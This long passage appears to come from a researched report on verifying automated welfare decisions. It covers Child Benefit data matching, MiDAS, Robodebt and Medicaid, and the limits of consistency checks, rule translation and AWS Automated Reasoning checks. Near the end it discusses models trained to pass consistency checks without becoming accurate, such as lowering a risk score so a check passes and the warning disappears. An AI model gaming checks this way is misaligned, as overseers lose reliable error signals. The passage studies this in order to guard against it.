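The first two figures come from The Detail and the last two from the National Audit Office. The increase from 3,673 to 14,994 came from a month of casework on families whose payments had already stopped. Of these figures, 14,156 is the best count of eligible families who lost payments, because HMRC had also suspended payments to the families it later cleared through payroll records.

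The same minister's answer gave the number of incorrect claims as 1,019, or 4.3%, with 7,781 still open. Eligible families were quicker to confirm, so the open cases were mostly ineligible claims, and by April the number of ineligible claims had risen almost ninefold to 9,010. An agency that judges a check by its first few weeks of results can overrate or underrate it, depending on which cases the agency closes first.

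The drop from 14,994 to 14,156 is harder to explain. The National Audit Office reports that HMRC had completed 93% of the eligible cases by the end of December. That is about 13,200 cases, fewer than the minister had reported a month earlier. Either the two counts define a confirmed case differently or HMRC later reversed its decision on some families.

The Detail also compares the 63% with a 46% error rate in the pilot. The 46% equals the share of pilot matches that were eligible or cleared by payroll records, but HMRC cleared the payroll cases before suspending anyone. The comparable figure for families suspended in the pilot is 39%.

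### The redesign of March 2026

HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October 2025 and restarted in March 2026 with a different process. Some of the changes make a match more reliable. The Home Office now includes sea and rail crossings in its data, and staff check payroll records before they open an enquiry. They also exclude claimants from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, children born after the absence, and families who remain eligible under international agreements.

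Other changes make a false match less harmful. Families get at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments. If they don't reply, they get another month before it makes a final decision. HMRC asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four, and sends the long questionnaire only to people whose first answers suggest they need it. It opened 50 new enquiries a week at first and 100 a week from late April, compared with 5,240 in a single week in October, so a new fault would affect far fewer families.

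### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, went from a mismatch to a finding of fraud. Michigan's unemployment agency used it to decide fraud cases automatically from October 2013 to August 2015. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling in a lawsuit by claimants, calls the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency wrote. An automatic case went through these steps:

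1. MiDAS found a discrepancy between the wages an employer reported and a claimant's eligibility.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 by post.
3. If the claimant didn't reply in time, it recorded that she had knowingly misrepresented or concealed information. Certain answers had the same result, even if she denied any intention to mislead.
4. It demanded repayment and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
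5. If she neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the agency could take her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

A wage discrepancy shows only that two records differ. To find fraud, the agency also had to know that it had overpaid the claimant and that she had meant to deceive it. MiDAS could not assess intent, so it treated the discrepancy as deliberate deception.

The discrepancy itself was often a product of the calculation. An earlier ruling in the same litigation, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, sets out the claimants' account of a method called income spreading. MiDAS divided a claimant's earnings for a quarter equally among its weeks. Suppose a worker earns 6,500 dollars in the first five weeks of a quarter and then loses her job. Spread over 13 weeks, her earnings come to 500 a week, so the eight weeks in which she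 truthfully reported no income look like false reports. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of an appeal in the case, describes the resulting rule as an automatic finding of fraud for anyone who reported no income in one week of a quarter with earnings. As a constraint, this is

¬(earnings in the quarter ∧ no income reported for some week)

Many honest claimants break it, because people often lose their jobs in the middle of a quarter.

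The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later confirmed that averaging was a common cause of wrong findings, accounting for 72% of the reversals in one group of cases (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). The US Department of Labor had by then disallowed the practice.

### What the 93% covers

The 93% error rate often given for MiDAS comes from a partial review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state had reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged, and that 20,965 of those reviewed (93%) were not fraud. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, applies the figure to the whole system between 2013 and 2015.

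The agency's later reviews covered more cases and found lower rates:

| Findings reviewed | Number | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer only, full review | 40,195 | 85% |
| Partly handled by staff, full review | 22,589 | 44% |

The last two rows come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Together they imply that the agency reversed about 70% of 62,784 findings, a total that excludes 4,955 cases claimants had already appealed. If the 40,195 cases include the 22,427 from the first review, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining computer-only findings, a lower rate than in the first review.

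All of these rates concern findings of fraud. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, most of the reversals involved people who had been overpaid but hadn't intended fraud. So the check may have been right about an overpayment in many of the cases counted as errors. The review also included only cases with a fraud finding, so the 93% isn't the share of all unemployment claims that the agency decided wrongly.

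The 44% is further evidence that a human decision may add little. Staff could make the fraud findings themselves, but they applied the same logic trees, which treated a missing reply as fraud.

Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer identified. In 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, and in January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

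### Robodebt and the averaging of annual income

Australia made a similar error with annual figures in Robodebt, a government scheme that compared people's reported income with tax records to find overpaid benefits. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations in its July report.

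Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave one figure for the year. Services Australia, the agency that now runs these payments, says it used averaged tax data to calculate debts when a difference between the two remained unexplained.

A hypothetical benefit pays 600 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar of income above 150. A woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for the first half of the tax year. She then leaves her job to study, claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, and correctly reports no income.

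| | Actual | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each working fortnight | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Income in each benefit fortnight | 0 | 1,000 |
| Income for the year | 26,000 | 26,000 |
| Benefit due in each benefit fortnight | 600 | 175 |
| Overpayment across 13 benefit fortnights | 0 | 5,525 |

Her reports are consistent with the tax record, because someone who earned 26,000 over the year could have earned anything from 0 to 26,000 during the benefit fortnights. The contradiction appears only when the program uses an average for the fortnights it has no data for, which assumes that she earned the same amount all year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who wrote a report for the inquiry, notes that this is particularly unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

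Annual totals can support a valid check. If someone receives benefits all year and reports no income, a tax record of 2,600 contradicts her reports. But averaging that total can't give the size of the debt, and it can miss real debts as well as produce false ones. Here it gives 100 a fortnight, which is under the 150 threshold, so she seems to owe nothing. If she earned the 2,600 in a single fortnight, however, she wasn't entitled to that fortnight's 600 in benefits.

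The inquiry's report, as quoted by Self-Employed Australia, calls it unsound to think that averaging alone could prove a debt. A penalty also required proof that the person had failed to report a change in income. The scheme also broke the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary from Australia's financial regulator. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based even partly on averaging.

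### A rule with a built-in tolerance

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, also compares what applicants report with electronic records. Under its federal rule, 42 CFR 435.952, two incomes are "reasonably compatible" if they lead to the same decision, meaning that both are above the relevant limit or both are at or below it. States can also allow a tolerance when the incomes fall on opposite sides of the limit, and 10% is a common choice.

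With the invented limit of 2,100 a month and a tolerance of 10% of the stated income, the rule works like this:

| Stated income | Income in the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 | 1,900 | Compatible, and within the limit |
| 1,200 | 2,050 | Compatible, because both are within the limit |
| 2,250 | 2,600 | Compatible, because both are over the limit |
| 2,050 | 2,150 | Compatible, because the gap across the limit is only 5% |
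| 1,900 | 2,300 | Not compatible, because the gap across the limit is 21% |

When the figures are compatible, the state must use them to decide and can't ask for payslips. When they aren't, it must ask for more information, which can be a statement that reasonably explains the difference. It can't refuse, end or reduce coverage because of the data until it has asked for that information and given the person notice and the right to a hearing.

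The second row shows the main difference from an ordinary tolerance, which would flag a gap of 850 even though the person qualifies under either figure. This rule works for coverage with a single income limit, but it would work badly for a benefit like the one in the Robodebt example, where each extra dollar can change the amount due.

The tolerance also lets some errors through. If the data in the fourth row are right, the person is over the limit and gets coverage anyway. The state accepts some of these mistakes so that it sends fewer requests to people whose figures are slightly out of date.

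Averaging can still produce a false mismatch under this rule. A person with quarterly wages of 6,900 averages 2,300 a month, but she may have since lost her overtime and now earn 1,900. The mismatch leads to a question, though, and she can explain that her hours have changed.

### Notice and the burden of proof

After a mismatch, someone has to find out which record is wrong, and the agency decides what happens if nobody does.

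| System | What the person received | If she didn't reply |
|---|---|---|
| Child Benefit, 2025 | A letter announcing the suspension | HMRC ended the benefit |
| Child Benefit, from March 2026 | A letter, with payments continuing for at least a month | HMRC suspends payment, then decides after another month |
| MiDAS | A questionnaire | The agency recorded fraud |
| Robodebt | A letter about the discrepancy | The agency could calculate a debt by averaging |
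| Medicaid | A request for information | The state may end coverage, with notice and a right to a hearing |

A lawyer quoted by LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, says Robodebt moved the burden of proof from the agency to the people receiving benefits. The same was true of MiDAS and of Child Benefit in 2025.

Silence is weak evidence of wrongdoing because honest people also fail to reply. Of the 680 alarms at the start of this section, 300 were real and 380 were false. If 60% of the people with real alarms and 25% of those with false alarms don't answer, the agency has 275 unanswered letters, of which 95 (35%) went to people who had done nothing wrong.

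Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff in the Michigan lawsuits, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 a staff member opened a fraud case against her, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. A year later, because she hadn't replied, the agency recorded fraud and demanded $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting the agency's emails and neglecting its letters because she was no longer seeking benefits. Her failure to reply isn't evidence that she had lied in 2013. The questionnaire didn't warn claimants that silence would lead to a finding of fraud, although a consultant had advised the agency to make clear that a reply was required.

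A notice is also of little use if it omits the reason for the suspicion. MiDAS questionnaires gave no facts about the alleged fraud, so a claimant couldn't tell which employer or weeks to dispute. To answer a mismatch, a person needs to see the conflicting figures, where each came from, and the rule that connects them. An agency that checks AI decisions should be able to supply all of these, because the check already used them.

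Some people can't produce the evidence an agency wants. In 2025 HMRC asked for return tickets, a letter from the child's school, bank statements and a summary from a doctor, but someone who had never travelled had no return ticket to send. In Michigan, a weekly breakdown of wages could settle many cases, but the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency reported that even it often had difficulty getting this from employers.

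It makes sense for whoever can check most easily to check first. HMRC already held the payroll records that cleared 5,327 families, so those families could have kept their payments without filling in a form. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Australia's welfare agency generally stop recovering a debt while the person disputes it. It also recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek a review, and that governments open the rules behind those decisions to independent experts.

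### The case for data matching

Despite these failures, agencies still have reason to compare records. HMRC estimates that fraud and error led to £270 million of Child Benefit overpayments in 2024–25, or 2% of spending. Most of this fraud and error arises because families don't report a change in their circumstances. Without outside data, HMRC would have to let these payments continue or regularly ask all 6.9 million families to prove their eligibility. A spokesperson told The Detail that using travel data meant HMRC contacted fewer than 2% of them.

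The matches also identified many payments that should have stopped. HMRC puts the gross savings from the first rollout at 60 million pounds. That is less than half the 128 million it had expected for the year, partly because it opened fewer enquiries than planned. It had projected from the pilot that it would save 366 million over five years and return about 14 pounds for every pound spent. The government usually expects a return of at least 3 pounds. The National Audit Office concluded that the experience shouldn't deter HMRC from trying new methods.

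Those returns leave out the harm the false alarms did to families. By April 2026, HMRC had paid only 3,200 pounds in compensation to 51 people, but that total is a poor measure of the harm because claimants had to show financial loss or distress. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls about the first rollout and couldn't calculate how long eligible families had waited for their money.

HMRC could also have given families a month's notice before suspending payments and kept nearly all of the estimated savings. At 27.05 pounds a week, an extra month of Child Benefit for one child costs about 117 pounds. Paying an extra month to all 9,010 families later found ineligible would have cost about 1.1 million pounds if each had one child, or 1.8 million if each had two. That is 2% to 3% of the estimated savings, and HMRC could have tried to recover some of it. The 14,156 eligible families would have had a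 month to reply before losing any money, and the payroll check could have cleared more than a third of them without a reply.

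## Wrong outputs that pass every check

Suppose the agency had always used a program that outputs "not eligible" for every household. The program would pass C1, which forbids only certain approvals, and C2, which forbids only certain automatic payments. It would also pass C3, because its decisions would never change. But it would be wrong about every household that qualifies.

### A lower limit on errors and no upper limit

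Suppose a tester asks a model for each of 1,000 households' incomes and for how far each income is below the limit. The two answers fail to add up for 80 households. If the rules and records are right, each of those pairs contains at least one wrong answer, so at least 80 of the 2,000 answers (4%) are wrong. More generally, if a check covers separate groups of k answers and a share v of the groups violate it, the error rate e satisfies

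e ≥ v / k

The other 920 pairs passed, but they could contain any number of wrong answers. If a household earns 2,000 and the model answers that it earns 1,900 and is 200 below the limit, both answers are wrong, but the pair passes because they are consistent with each other. All 2,000 answers could therefore be wrong. Even if all 1,000 pairs had passed, the error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, and a million more passes wouldn't narrow that range.

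The 4% figure also depends on no answer appearing in more than one pair. If all 80 failed pairs shared one wrong answer, it could explain every violation. False alarms lower the figure too. In Terragni's tests of rules about wording, only around 62% of the violations that people examined were real faults. At that rate, about 50 of the 80 violations would be real, which would lower the figure to 2.5%.

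For numerical answers, a violation also gives a minimum error. If two answers should be equal but differ by g, at least one is off by g/2 or more.

A pass is some evidence that an answer is right if wrong answers often fail. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, the check caught 60% of the 500 wrong ones, so 200 of the 9,320 unflagged decisions (2.1%) were wrong, compared with 5% overall. If the check had caught only 5% of the wrong decisions, about 5% of the unflagged ones would have been wrong. The agency can't learn the catch rate from the check's own results, so it has to establish the correct decision for some of the cases that passed. If it audits 300 of them at random and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passing decisions are wrong.

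### Four causes of missed errors

In these variants of the benefits case, the model's decision is wrong and no check fails:

- *No rule covers the matter.* The law excludes households with savings above 10,000, but the agency never wrote a constraint about savings. The model approves a household with 40,000 in the bank. C1 passes because it tests only residence and income.
- *The rule misstates the policy.* The law counts income before tax, but the checking program uses income after tax. A household earns 2,250 before tax and 1,900 after it. The model also uses 1,900, so it outputs "eligible" and C1 passes.
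- *The output and the record share one wrong source.* An employer's letter gives last year's pay. A clerk copies the figure into the income field, and the model reads the same letter. The two figures agree because they are copies of one mistake.
- *The question needs judgement that no recorded field captures.* A claimant who misses an interview keeps her benefit if she had a good reason. The file has a box for whether she gave a reason, and she did. The model decides that looking after a sick neighbour wasn't good enough. The recorded facts are compatible with either decision.

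More rules would help with the savings but not with the employer's letter, which takes a newer payslip to correct. The tax error becomes harder to find if the agency uses the same language model to decide cases and write the checking rules, because the model may misread the law the same way both times.

A case can also pass a rule that never applied to it. Rebmann and colleagues use constraints on business processes that apply only when a triggering step occurs. If a company requires staff to check a purchase order before approving it, approval is the trigger, so a purchase that nobody approved passes even if nobody checked the order. The number of passes means little without the number of cases in which the rule applied.

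### Rules from experts and process models

Experts write most rules by hand. In *An Agentic Retrieval Framework for Autonomous Context-Aware Data Quality Assessment*, Fadlallah, Mubrarak and colleagues (2026) point out that this takes a lot of specialist knowledge, which makes large sets of rules hard to build and maintain. They add that the right rules depend on how people will use the data, since records good enough for a first look may not be good enough for a regulator's audit. Rules written for one purpose can therefore miss errors that matter for another.

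Fadlallah and colleagues have language models write the rules from a description of the intended use. These models can produce rules that are unrealistic or won't run, so the system reviews each rule for feasibility before using it. This review can catch a rule that refers to a missing column, but it would probably miss one that uses last year's income limit, because that rule is realistic and runs.

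Rebmann and colleagues use a program to extract rules from reference process models, which are diagrams of recommended ways to run common processes such as purchasing. The rules cover the order of steps, which steps must or must not occur together, and who may perform them. For example, someone must approve a purchase order before the goods arrive, and nobody may both approve and reject the same order.

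In one example, a company creates an order, records the arrival of the goods, enters the invoice, checks its amount and pays. Comparing these steps with the rules from a purchasing diagram shows that nobody approved the order. But the diagram doesn't cover checking the amount or paying, so the company would miss a mistake in those steps unless it also used rules from an invoicing diagram.

Using every diagram in a large collection creates the opposite problem, because it yields tens of thousands of rules and many don't apply to a given company. For example, a rule that requires a goods receipt before an invoice would raise false alarms in a sales department that never receives goods. The program therefore selects the rules that look relevant, but it might leave out one that would have caught an error.

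### Translating policy text into rules

A language model can also translate a written policy into formal rules that a program can test. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) sets two criteria for this translation. *Coverage* means the formal rules represent every relevant requirement in the written policy. *Faithfulness* means the written policy justifies every formal rule. In the examples above, the missing savings rule is a failure of coverage, and the confusion over tax is a failure of faithfulness.

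The paper's procedure tests coverage by splitting the policy into numbered requirements and linking each formal rule to one of them. It tests faithfulness by having a model describe each formal rule in English, given only that rule, and comparing the description with the original requirement. It also compares the formal rules with a model's judgement of recorded actions. The paper acknowledges that this last test measures agreement with the model's interpretation of the policy, which may be wrong.

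Testing a translation on a few cases can miss serious mistakes. Suppose the policy requires residence and an income of at most 2,100, and the translator reverses the limit to "at least 2,100". For a non-resident household with an income of 1,900, the correct rule and the reversed rule both give "not eligible". Testing a resident household with the same income would reveal the error, because only the correct rule gives "eligible".

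Some policies have no single correct formal translation. A rule that accepts households that "are resident and have a young child or a low income" could mean that every household must be resident, or that a low income is enough by itself. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) warns that if a translator silently picks one reading, verification can succeed while checking the wrong rule. Its system, VERIMED, uses a solver to test whether formal versions of a requirement are equivalent. If they keep disagreeing, it treats the requirement as ambiguous and uses a case on which they differ to help clarify the wording. In the household example, this could be a non-resident household with a low income. The method can't reveal a misreading that all the versions share.

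### How often translations are wrong

The best recent measurements concern software rather than benefits law. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) tested Monty, a system that turns English statements about a program into formal ones. A language model generates several candidates, and Monty chooses among them. On the main dataset, it succeeded 89.7% of the time with the model GPT-oss and 75.7% with Qwen2.5-Coder.

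Even at the higher figure of 89.7%, a policy with 40 rules would have about four wrong translations on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting all 40 right would be about 1%. Benefits rules may be easier or harder to translate than statements about software, so this is only an illustration.

Monty did worse when the English statement was misleading or incorrect. The paper attributes this partly to a bias in language models toward producing statements that look valid. When translating an agency's published policy into a checking program, a model with this bias might correct a mistake in the policy, and the agency wouldn't learn that the program differed from the text.

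*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) studied policies that control who may use which computer resources. A model explained a policy in English and then tried to rebuild it from its own explanation. The rebuilt policy was often not equivalent to the original. The best reasoning model produced an equivalent policy 93.7% of the time, while models without reasoning did so 15.4% to 45.8% of the time. The paper gives two different figures for the worst reasoning model, 86.4% and 36.0%.

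The answer keys in this field also contain errors. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) examined benchmark datasets for translating English into a logic of time and event order, and removed 48.43% of the data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. Its system scored 96.4% and 100% on two strictly filtered datasets. For driving law, the main obstacle was a gap between the law's vocabulary and the basic statements available for building formulas. An agency has the same problem if its law refers to "good reason" but its system has no variable for it.

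The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) reports that the most common way to verify a translated rule is to check that it is well formed. A program can do this easily, but checking whether the rule has the right meaning is still an open problem. Solvers give rigorous but partial answers, while language models can assess the whole meaning but can't guarantee that the assessment is correct.

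### What Amazon's checks guarantee

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a product that checks language models' answers against policies translated into formal logic. AWS has narrowed its claims about the product. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised "a verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. The release announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), instead promised "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that responses follow defined business rules and domain knowledge.

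According to *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on checking financial answers, the product implements the approach in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025). A language model translates a written policy into formal rules that a solver can read, each with an English version.

The product's documentation, AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, describes these steps:

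1. The customer uploads a policy document of up to 50,000 characters.
2. The software extracts formal rules and variables. It also produces a report that scores their coverage and accuracy and links each one to the source text.
3. The customer reviews the rules and tests them on sample questions and answers.
4. When the system is in use, AI models translate each new response into the policy's variables, and the software tests the result with formal logic.

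Let P be the written policy and A the response, and let P\* and A\* be their formal translations. When the software finds a response valid, it has proved

P\* ⊨ A\*

The customer wants to know whether the policy implies the response. The proof establishes this only if the policy was translated into logic correctly and the translation of the response captures everything relevant. AI models produce both translations, so the proof can't guarantee either condition.

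AWS states that a "valid" result covers only the parts of the input that the policy's variables capture. Its example is a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If no variable records whether a note is fake, the software might return "valid" for that statement. Similarly, it could return "valid" for a decision of "eligible" for the household with 40,000 in savings if the policy had no variable for savings.

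AWS also warns in the documentation that the software validates content exactly as received, even if somebody has manipulated it. The software can't detect that an employer's letter is out of date. Elsewhere, AWS describes automated reasoning as unsuitable for subjective decisions that require human judgement, which would include whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an interview.

Responses can also be invalid, satisfiable or impossible, according to AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding*. "Satisfiable" means the response could be right but depends on something it leaves out. "Impossible" means contradictions prevent any valid conclusion. The software can also report that a translation is ambiguous or that a problem is too complex. It never blocks a response, so the customer has to decide what to do with the findings.

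These checks can still prove that a response contradicts the formal rules and identify the rules involved. But a customer who treats "valid" as "correct" relies on two translations that nobody has proved right.

### Does consistency track accuracy?

More consistent systems might usually be more accurate, even though consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. The fullest test of this is probably the forecasting study that Paleka and colleagues published in December 2024. They ran ten consistency checks on forecasters built from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1 models, all now old. The questions came from prediction websites and news articles. Because the researchers knew how each event had turned out, they could compare the forecasters' consistency with their Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if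 the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

They measured inconsistency mainly by the profit a trader could guarantee. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The 0.6 implies 0.4 for the event, so the model has in effect set two prices for one thing. In the researchers' imagined market, a trader who moves a price from a to b earns ln(b/a) if the answer turns out to be yes and ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) if it turns out to be no. The trader's best choice is to move the prices to 0.449 and 0.551, which sum to 1:

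| Trade | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Move the event from 0.5 to 0.449 | −0.1065 | +0.0962 |
| Move the negation from 0.6 to 0.551 | +0.1166 | −0.0861 |
| Total profit | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The profit is about 0.01 either way, which is just enough to count as a failed check.

The next table gives the correlation between this measure and the Brier score across forecasters. A positive value means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

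| Check | What it requires | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | P(A and B) is within the limits that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
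| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Or | P(A or B) is within the limits that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second measure counts how many standard deviations a set of forecasts is from consistency. The correlations for all ten checks together were higher with this measure, at 0.85 and 0.66.

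These figures come from few forecasters. The paper lists 15, several of which use the same model with different prompts, and the analysis leaves out any that did worse than guessing. With 14 independent forecasters, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The correlations of −0.36 for negation and 0.49 for all ten checks on news questions could therefore be due to chance. The evidence for the conditional check is more convincing because its correlation was at least 0.69 on both sets of questions and with both measures.

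Some of the relationship also reflects general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues report that the models' error rates on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on website questions and 0.38 on news questions. The correlations for the trader's measure across all ten checks were only slightly stronger. Paleka and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Raj and colleagues that found little or no correlation between paraphrase consistency and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

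The correlations compare whole forecasters. They may help an agency choose between two models, but they don't show whether a particular answer that passed the checks is right.

### Passing with 50% for everything

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question uses no information about the world, yet it passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks, as Paleka and colleagues note. By the conditions in the table, it also passes the consequence, "and", "or" and "and-or" checks, making seven of the ten in all. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5, and it fails the chained conditional and "but" checks for similar reasons.

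On the news questions, the three checks that a forecaster fails by giving the same answer every time also have the highest correlations with accuracy. This suggests that checks a forecaster can't pass this way are better indicators of accuracy. The pattern is weaker on the website questions, where the correlation for the "but" check was only 0.20 by the trader's measure.

Passing all ten checks wouldn't prove accuracy either. A forecaster could be certain of one possible future, down to every election result and share price, and give each event in that future a probability of 1 and every other event 0. These probabilities would pass all ten checks, no matter how wrong the predicted future turned out to be.

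### Making forecasts consistent

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by making them consistent. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, asks the model related questions and replaces its answer with the price the trader would choose. In the example above, it would replace 0.5 with 0.449. The program can repeat this process on its own outputs. After four rounds, the results on news questions were:

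| Check used for the adjustment | Failures of that check, before and after | Brier score (0.185 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43%, 9% | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27%, 3% | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 43%, 6% and 27%, 2% | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 27%, 20% | 0.173 |

All four versions became more consistent on the chosen check, but two became slightly more accurate and two slightly less. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy. The version based on negation also became less consistent overall, with its average violation across all ten checks rising from 0.030 to 0.046. On the conditional check, its average violation rose from 0.062 to 0.131.

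Accuracy can fall partly because the trader's guaranteed profit comes from the two forecasts together, so one of them can still get worse. For example, if the event happens, changing its forecast from 0.5 to 0.449 raises the squared error from 0.25 to about 0.30, although the forecast for the negation improves. If the model answers the negated questions less accurately than the original ones, adjusting the original answers toward agreement with the negated ones will usually make the original answers less accurate.

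### Random and targeted searches

The number of violations a tester finds also depends on which inputs they try. Fluri and colleagues tested this on Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine, using positions that they could rotate or mirror without changing the game. They generated positions at random in one test, and in another used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies the most promising candidates, to search for positions where the engine's outputs were most inconsistent.

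| Difference between equivalent boards | Random search | Targeted search |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9% |
| More than 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| More than 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| More than 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| More than 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09% |

The targeted search found nine times as many of the largest contradictions as the random search. It found fewer small ones because it targeted large ones. Two more runs gave similar results, and one of them found a difference above 1 between two scores, which the random search never did. At least one of those two scores must have been off by more than 0.5.

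Such errors can affect real games. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move for Black and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

Giving the engine eight times as many search steps per position reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also tested Stockfish, another superhuman engine, and concluded that an engine's consistency doesn't necessarily correspond to its playing strength.

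An agency can estimate how often contradictions occur in ordinary work by checking a random sample of its own files, but it needs a targeted search to find out how bad they can get. The difference matters if applicants can reword a claim and resubmit it, because an applicant who keeps trying until the model approves is carrying out a targeted search herself. In the human-rights experiment, the model looked stable until the researchers reworded the most important fact.

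### Training a system to pass the checks

A model trained to avoid violations can learn to correct its wrong answers or to change its right answers to match the wrong ones. The output for the invented household fails C2 because it combines a risk score of 0.82 with the instruction "pay automatically". Training might teach the model to send such files to a caseworker, or to give them a score of 0.69, which also satisfies C2 but removes the warning.

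Fluri and colleagues tried prompting models to be consistent about negation, as a simple substitute for training. The model had to write the opposite question and answer both questions together. The table shows the share of tests with a violation above 0.2 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, original prompt | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
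| GPT-3.5-turbo, negation prompt | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4, original prompt | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, negation prompt | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |

Both models became more consistent about negation and less consistent about paraphrases. The decline on paraphrases is uncertain, since GPT-4 had only five more failures among 104 questions. Fluri and colleagues treat it as a small piece of evidence that improving one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily improve others. Similarly, asking all six deadline questions at once removed gpt-5.4's contradictions without making its verdicts more accurate.

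Training on violations can also work well. Kang and colleagues improved their video model by training it on corrections generated by their assertions. Those corrections relied on knowing which answer was likely to be wrong. If a car appears in one frame, vanishes in the next and then returns, the detector probably missed it in the middle frame. A contradiction between a risk score and a payment instruction doesn't indicate which of the two is likely to be wrong.

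Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could "Goodhart" consistency if developers train on it. The term comes from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The correlations between consistency and accuracy came from models that nobody had trained to pass these checks, so they may not hold for a model trained to pass them. The lower limit on errors would still be valid, but violations could fall to zero while the number of errors stayed the same.

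Paleka and colleagues suggest two ways to make it harder for a model to learn to pass only specific checks. Developers could draw a random selection of checks for each question, or train a second model to invent checks that the first is likely to fail. They can also keep some checks out of training. If violations become less frequent on the trained checks but not on the others, the model has probably learned to pass only the trained ones. The negation version of ArbitrageForecaster would have failed this test, because its conditional forecasts got worse.

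None of these methods would expose the forecaster that is certain of one wrong future, because its answers never contradict each other. To find its mistakes, someone has to compare its forecasts with what happened. In a benefits office, this means working out the correct decision for a random sample of files, including those that passed every check.
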